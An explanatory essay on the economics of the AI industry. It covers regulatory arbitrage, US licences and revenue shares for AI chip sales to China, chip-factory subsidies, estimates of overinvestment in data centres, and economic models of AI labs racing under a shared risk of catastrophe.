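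Large companies gain further leverage by dealing with several governments at once. *AI Regulation: Competition, Arbitrage & Regulatory Capture* (Filippo Lancieri, Laura Edelson and Stefan Bechtold, 2025) describes how governments compete by using AI, privacy and copyright law to help their own industries, and how companies take advantage of that rivalry. A company can threaten to move its business or withhold a product from a strict jurisdiction, a form of regulatory arbitrage. In May 2023, about a week after asking the Senate for a licensing agency, Altman said that OpenAI might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the AI Act. He withdrew the remark within days.

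Companies can use regulatory arbitrage only if governments have different rules, but different rules are expensive to follow. Lancieri and his co-authors argue that governments and companies therefore have to weigh the risks of arbitrage against those of fragmentation. The American campaign for a single federal law is an attempt to end fragmentation. Its supporters say that 50 state regimes would slow development and give China an advantage, according to Stan. A strict federal law would also end fragmentation, so a company that supports a national law only if it is light is asking for less regulation as well as uniform regulation.

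### Licences to sell AI chips to China

The closest match to Krueger's import licences is the American system of licences for selling advanced AI chips to China, which began in October 2022. Suppose a chip sells for $30,000 outside China, and the US government allows sales of only 100,000 chips to China. If Chinese buyers will pay $40,000 each at that quantity, the limit creates a price gap of $10,000 a chip, or $1 billion in all.

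Who receives the $1 billion depends on who controls the scarce chips:

- If Nvidia holds the licence and charges $40,000, Nvidia receives it.
- If Nvidia charges its usual $30,000, the approved Chinese buyers receive it, because they get chips worth $40,000 to them.
- If smugglers bring in chips without a licence, they receive the gap on those chips, less what they spend on avoiding detection.

Banned chips, at least, do sell for more in China than in the US. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that servers containing Nvidia's B200 chips were selling in China for about 50% more than similar products in the US.

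Unlike an Indian importer in the 1960s, who profited from the cap, Nvidia would usually earn more without one, because it already makes a large profit on each chip. If its suppliers have spare capacity, permission to sell one more chip in China is worth $30,000 to Nvidia, the difference between the Chinese price and the cost of production. If the suppliers are at full capacity, Nvidia would otherwise sell that chip to another customer for $30,000, so permission is worth only $10,000. In both cases Nvidia has reason to lobby for looser limits.

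The limits benefit Huawei, which faces less competition in China, and American AI companies, which have weaker Chinese rivals and more chips to buy at home. In late 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon and Microsoft supported the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chip makers serve American customers before selling to China. Nvidia opposed the bill, and Congress left it out of that year's defence legislation. Security advocates who supported the bill were like the Baptists in Yandle's account, and large chip buyers were their allies.

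Companies compete for access to the Chinese market partly through engineering. Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 chips to fall below the 2022 US export limits, and then the H20 to fall below the stricter limits of 2023. The firms Krueger described built factories they did not need in order to qualify for licences. Designing a deliberately slower chip is a similar cost, although customers can use the chip. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 also needed a licence, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and orders it could no longer use.

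Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, made the company's case to President Trump in person. In August 2025 Trump confirmed that Nvidia could sell the H20 in China if it gave the US government 15% of the revenue, and AMD, a rival chip maker, accepted the same terms for its MI308. Trump said he had first asked for 20%. The arrangement resembles McChesney's rent extraction, since the government blocked a trade and then charged for permitting it, although the money was meant for the government rather than a politician's campaign. The arrangement brought in little money, as Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia reported only about $50 million in H20 sales for the quarter ending in October.

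In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, which is more than six times as fast as the H20, to approved Chinese customers in return for a 25% cut. A rule issued in January 2026 limited the total computing power of the H200s shipped to China to half the total shipped to American customers. Independent laboratories in the US had to test the chips first. The US Constitution forbids export taxes, and the government collected its share through a 25% tariff on the chips as they entered the country on their way to China. Nvidia said in February that the government had approved small quantities but that it had not yet earned revenue from them. In March, Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* reported an apparent feud between the Commerce Department and the White House over new chip export rules.

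A revenue share gives taxpayers rent that the licence holder would have kept. In the example, 25% of a $40,000 sale is $10,000, which equals the price gap. Nvidia cannot pass the charge on by raising its price, because Chinese buyers would then take fewer than the permitted 100,000 chips. Nvidia still gains $20,000 on each chip if its suppliers have spare capacity, but otherwise it gains nothing by selling to China instead of to its other customers. Either way, the charge gives Nvidia less reason to spend money on winning permission.

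This is also the advantage of a tariff in Krueger's model. But an ordinary tariff has a published rate, and anyone who pays it can import the goods. With the chip licences, officials still choose the buyers and set the quantity, and the 15% share came out of private bargaining. Companies can keep lobbying over all of these decisions. The government also gains a financial reason to approve sales. At a rate of 25%, it would receive $2.5 billion from $10 billion of exports, whatever the chips were used for.

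The security argument for the controls is that AI depends on advanced chips, which China cannot yet make in sufficient quantity, partly because the US and its allies also restrict sales of chip-making equipment. China could use more capable AI for cyberattacks, intelligence and weapons, and Nvidia's price does not reflect that risk to other people. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese lab DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips, which suggests that the controls had an effect. Huang argues that the controls give Huawei a protected home market and encourage Chinese developers to stop relying on American technology. The controls could plausibly cause a chip shortage in China first and a stronger Chinese competitor later.

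Whether to allow chip sales to China depends more on the harm to US security than on how the rent is divided. If each chip sold caused $50,000 of expected harm to the US, selling it would be a mistake even with a 25% charge, because Nvidia and the government together gain only $30,000. If the harm were close to zero, a ban would give up that $30,000 for almost no benefit. A charge could in principle be set equal to the harm, but Trump's account of haggling over the H20 suggests that bargaining determined the rate.

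### Subsidies for chip factories

Semiconductor subsidies make companies compete for government money. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion in manufacturing incentives, mostly for grants that the Commerce Department awarded case by case. In February 2024 the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, said that makers of the most advanced chips had asked for more than $70 billion, but she planned to spend $28 billion on them. Because requests exceeded the planned funding, applicants had reason to spend money on lobbying and to exaggerate how much help they needed.

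The same law created a 25% tax credit for building chip factories, which Congress later raised to 35%. Any company that met the conditions could claim it, so companies did not have to compete for it. But the credit also pays companies that would have built the same factory without it, whereas a well-informed official awarding grants could turn them down. Public money helps to build factories through both the grants and the credit, while Krueger's licence-seekers produced nothing. The likely waste is the effort spent on applications and the money spent on factories that cost more than they are worth.

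In August 2025 the US government converted about $8.9 billion of support for Intel into a stake of roughly 10%. As with the revenue share on chips, taxpayers may recover part of what the company received. But the government now profits when Intel does well and also decides on the subsidies, tariffs and export licences that affect Intel's competitors.

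## Whether spending on the AI race is wasted

Five American companies expect to spend up to $828 billion in 2026 on data centres, chips and other equipment, much of it for AI. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, puts Amazon at $220 billion, Alphabet at up to $205 billion, Microsoft at about $170 billion, Meta at up to $145 billion and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, at up to $88 billion. In the third quarter, all except Microsoft spent more on these investments than their operations brought in.

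The $828 billion is about 4,600 times the $180 million in political donations ahead of the midterms, so if even a small percentage of it were wasted, the waste would exceed everything the industry spends on politics. Many economists would not call this spending rent-seeking, because the companies are not asking a government for a privilege. But the contest models still apply if a company earns its return by taking business from rivals.

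### How a race leads to too much investment

Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a data centre that will earn $12 billion, of which $8 billion comes from customers who would otherwise have paid its rivals. The company makes a $2 billion profit. But only $4 billion of the revenue is new to the industry, and the rivals have already paid for the capacity that now stands idle. The data centre therefore benefits society only if customers gain more than $6 billion beyond what they pay, for instance through lower prices or better models.

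In *The AI Investment Cycle*, Goswami (2026) argues that heavy investment is the best choice for any large firm, whatever its rivals do, and that the resulting boom is not necessarily irrational or a disaster.

Rungcharoenkitkul (2026) estimates how much firms are overinvesting in AI in *The AI investment race*, a paper published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own. The paper models the boom as a contest for a few dominant positions. Each firm ignores the losses its investment causes its rivals, so together they invest more than the technology's returns to society justify. Using company accounts and disclosed deals, Rungcharoenkitkul estimates that actual investment is about 1.5 times the efficient level, which is the amount those returns would justify. The figure rises to about three times where demand is less elastic, meaning that customers buy little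 more when prices fall. A firm then has to fill new capacity mainly with its rivals' customers.

If investment is 1.5 times the efficient level, a third of it is excess, which would be $276 billion of the $828 billion. If investment is three times the efficient level, the excess would be $552 billion. The waste is smaller than the excess because customers still get some value from the extra capacity. If they value it at 60 cents per dollar of cost, for example, about $110 billion of the $276 billion is wasted.

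Debt adds a further cost. When revenue disappoints, indebted firms have to sell specialised equipment at the same time, which pushes down its price. The firms also depend on one another, because chip makers and cloud companies buy stakes in AI labs that then commit to buying their chips or computing power. BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026) used a contest model to estimate the sector's surplus, meaning revenue minus investment and debt payments. The surplus fell as investment rose, and could turn negative if AI proved half as productive as expected. The result is a warning for investors and lenders, but the surplus leaves out what customers gain.

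### What the spending leaves behind

People who see the spending as ordinary investment point out that the companies are building computing capacity, learning how to make better models and selling AI services at falling prices. According to BIS, studies of particular tasks often find time savings of 20 to 50%, while estimates for whole economies are below one percentage point of extra productivity growth a year. Even an extra 0.3 points a year for ten years would raise annual output by about $900 billion in a $30 trillion economy, roughly the size of the American one.

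*What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) infers large effects on growth from how much firms are investing. Heavy investment suggests that firms expect large returns, but in a contest they expect to take part of those returns from each other, so their spending is weaker evidence of benefits to society. The argument from investment also needs evidence that the last few hundred billion dollars were worth spending, since a somewhat smaller build-out might have produced most of the same gains.

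Earlier booms left useful things behind even when investors lost money. BIS compares the AI boom with the canal and railway manias, electrification in the 1920s and the dotcom boom. In each, a real breakthrough attracted more capital than commercial returns could justify, and the collapse in investment led to a recession. After the telecom bust of 2001, new companies bought long-lived equipment cheaply. *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* (Kshirsagar and Chen, 2026) argues that AI chips have too short a useful life for this to happen again. Buildings, power connections and knowledge of how to train models last longer.

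In Tullock's contest, less of the spending is wasted when some of it creates value for outsiders. Three competitors for a prize of 100 spend 66.7 in total. If half of that spending creates equal value for outsiders, the waste falls to 33.3.

Value that returns to the competitors leads them to spend more. Suppose each can recover half its spending by reselling equipment. A dollar of effort then costs only 50 cents, so the competitors double their spending to 133.3, and the part they cannot recover is still 66.7. Unlike cheaper or better services for customers, the resale value of data centres is therefore a poor answer to the charge of waste.

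### When the competitors share a danger

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan models a race that risks catastrophe as well as financial losses. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. A lab that finishes early is more likely to win a commercial prize. With three labs, one that is a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with a third if all three are level. But faster progress leaves less time for safety research, and a catastrophe at one lab destroys the value of every lab.

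A lab will accept another month of delay only if this reduces the danger by enough. Gan calls the required reduction a hurdle and measures it in cumulative hazard, where 1% is roughly one percentage point of catastrophe risk when the risk is low. With *N* labs, a monthly discount rate *r*, a contest strength *κ* and a prize that makes up a share *π* of the total value at stake, the hurdle for a racing lab is

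*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

Gan sets *N* = 3, *r* = 0.25%, *κ* = 0.075 and *π* = 0.5, which gives a hurdle of 8.3% a month. It has three parts:

- **Discounting (0.25%).** Delay means that the lab receives its payoff a month later.
- **Uncounted harm to others (0.50%).** The lab bears only a third of the danger its own speed adds, so delay must reduce the danger by three times as much before the lab will accept it.
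- **The contest (7.5%).** Delay gives rivals a better chance of winning the prize.

A rule that slowed every lab equally would leave their chances of winning unchanged. The labs as a group would then accept a month's delay for a reduction of only 0.25%. Gan's results for different arrangements are as follows:

| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Risk of catastrophe |
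|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, no reward for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These results describe a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of only 5 to 10%. Gan also assumed that racing labs use half their computing power for capability research, then chose the contest strength that would produce that result. The 7.5% is therefore the share that the other two parts leave unexplained, rather than a measurement of rivalry.

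The contest's share of the risk depends on which of two causes Gan removes first. Removing the reward for speed first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap to the risk under the common rule. If Gan first makes each lab count all the harm from its own research, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39% of the gap. Neither percentage is the true share, because the two causes multiply each other. When Gan starts from a 25% risk of catastrophe, the contest's share is 69% if it is removed first and 20% if it is removed second.

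Labs can lose more from shared danger than from wasted spending. If the prize is worth 100, the labs' total stake in Gan's model is worth 200, because each lab also has a business that survives losing the race. After allowing for risk and delay, that stake is worth about 48 under racing and 158 under the unrestricted common rule. The difference of 110 is well above the 66.7 that three competitors spend in Tullock's contest, but it falls to about 27 if the risk is 25%. Neither difference includes the harm a catastrophe would do to anyone outside the labs.

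One lab can do little by slowing down alone. If it slows to the pace set by the common rule, its rivals cut their research only from 50% to 35% of computing power, and the risk is still 57%.

Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. The companies agreed to internal safety controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and sets no limit on speed. In Gan's model, it could reduce the risk by increasing safety work, but would not slow the race. If every lab raised safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the risk would fall only from 75% to 54%, because the labs would offset part of the gain by racing faster. With the same safety effort, a common rule on speed would reduce the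 risk to 4%. Gan does not model how well the audits would work, so the accord could reduce the risk by more or less than the model predicts.

In Gan's model, each lab chooses a pace and keeps to it, but real labs can react when a rival stops. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor also paused, replied, "I think so." *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can react to each other in this way. If each sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by the point at which further progress would not be worth the danger even if the rival stood still. Both may race until disaster if they detect a stop too slowly, and both certainly will if each strongly suspects that the other will never stop.

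### Why the moat might reduce the danger

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they try to build artificial general intelligence. When more firms compete, a larger share of a fixed pool of resources goes to speed, which raises existential risk. Once there are enough firms, they race even though they expect success to leave them worse off. Consolidation can therefore sometimes improve welfare, which complicates the criticism of regulatory moats.

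Gan's table suggests the same trade-off. If a costly licence kept a fourth lab out, the risk would be 75% instead of 81%, and with only two labs it would be 53%. How far this holds in practice depends on how much danger each additional lab creates and how the remaining labs use their position. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that competition can also make firms too cautious, because some delay entry to learn from their rivals' experiments.

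Open publication could slow the race without keeping anyone out. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead. Each lab's research would also advance the frontier for everyone, so each would bear the full danger it added. In Gan's model, the labs then slow to the pace of the common rule.

This is a stronger condition than publishing model weights, since a lab can release a finished model while keeping its latest research secret. Any delay in publication restores part of the race, and foreign labs can use the findings too. Gan also assumes that contributing research has no downside for a lab beyond its effect on the race. Real labs pay for chips and staff, so each would be tempted to wait for the others' discoveries. The danger in Gan's model is loss of control over AI, so the result does not apply to the concern that publication helps people misuse AI.

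Gan's common rule would also suit the labs, since it maximises their joint payoff. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Bueno de Mesquita says that companies may support industry-wide rules because these reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up with rivals. A rule that companies support for this private reason could also benefit the public. But a cartel would also choose the pace that was best for its members. Gan's model alone is not enough to distinguish a safety rule from a cartel, because it omits both what customers lose by waiting and what outsiders would lose in a catastrophe.

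Adding those losses could separate the two. The rule that allows at most 12 months' delay lowers the risk from 75% to 47%. If waiting costs customers $1 trillion, a catastrophe would have to cost people outside the labs more than about $3.6 trillion for the rule to benefit them. If the rule reduced the risk by less, a catastrophe would have to cost them more to justify the same wait.

The effects of an agreement also depend on what it restricts. An agreement to slow research would free computing power for customers, who could use existing models more while they waited for better ones. An agreement to raise prices or limit sales would make customers worse off without making research safer. Gan's model supports treating the two kinds of agreement differently, but does not show that an antitrust exemption would be harmless.

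### The United States and China as competitors

One country can gain much of the value of AI without taking it from another. A Chinese hospital that uses AI to diagnose cancer does not stop an American hospital from doing the same. Countries compete over the benefits that only one side can have, such as military superiority, influence over other countries or the profits of the leading companies.

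Part of the spending is defensive, like the locks that Tullock's householders buy against burglars. Suppose two countries compete, and the winner gains 50 while the loser loses 50. Winning is then worth 100 more than losing, so in Tullock's basic contest each country spends 25. Because one country's gain is the other's loss, each ends up 25 worse off on average. Each would save its 25 if both stopped, but if only one stopped, the other could win with almost no spending and the country that stopped would lose 50. Each therefore has reason to continue even if it has no wish to dominate the other. Controls on chip exports are also part of this contest, since they reduce what the rival's spending can achieve.

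The case for racing is that the result may matter to the rest of the world, as it would if one government would use a decisive lead to coerce other countries and the other would not. Suppose third countries would lose 200 if the more dangerous side won. By competing on equal terms, the other side raises its chance of winning from zero to one half and saves them an expected 100, twice what the two competitors spend. A secure lead might also give the leader time to slow down at the most dangerous stage. These arguments are weaker if the main danger is losing control of the AI, because winning would not protect anyone from that.

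They also assume that a lead lasts. In an article on interest.co.nz, the economist Kenneth Rogoff argues that China has repeatedly copied or stolen American breakthroughs. If it can keep doing so, Rogoff writes, a permanent race is "a recipe for disaster", and lasting safety will require international cooperation, as it did with nuclear weapons.

An agreement to stop would depend on trust and on how quickly each side could detect cheating. Fudenberg and Koh note that their model may also apply to states. When trust is moderate, better monitoring can at first make an early stop less likely, because each side prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped. Stopping first becomes safe only when detection is fast enough. Large data centres are hard to hide, but an inspector would also need to know what their chips were doing.

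Rogoff describes the fear of losing ground to China as American technology companies' main argument against regulation. The companies stand to gain from this argument because it supports light rules, subsidies and faster construction. Nvidia and Anthropic both use it in their dispute over chip exports, even though their commercial interests are opposed. The rivalry can still be real, and security officials who have nothing to sell can make the same argument.

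Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports a forecast of $957 billion in capital spending in 2026 by nine large American and Chinese cloud companies. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) collects company plans that total $720 to $740 billion for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. If the forecast uses similar figures for those four, less than $240 billion remains for Oracle and the four Chinese companies (ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu) combined. The forecast leaves out spending by the Chinese state, and export controls limit how many advanced chips Chinese companies can buy, but the gap is still wide enough to suggest that the American companies are spending largely to keep up with each other and would have reason to continue if China slowed down.
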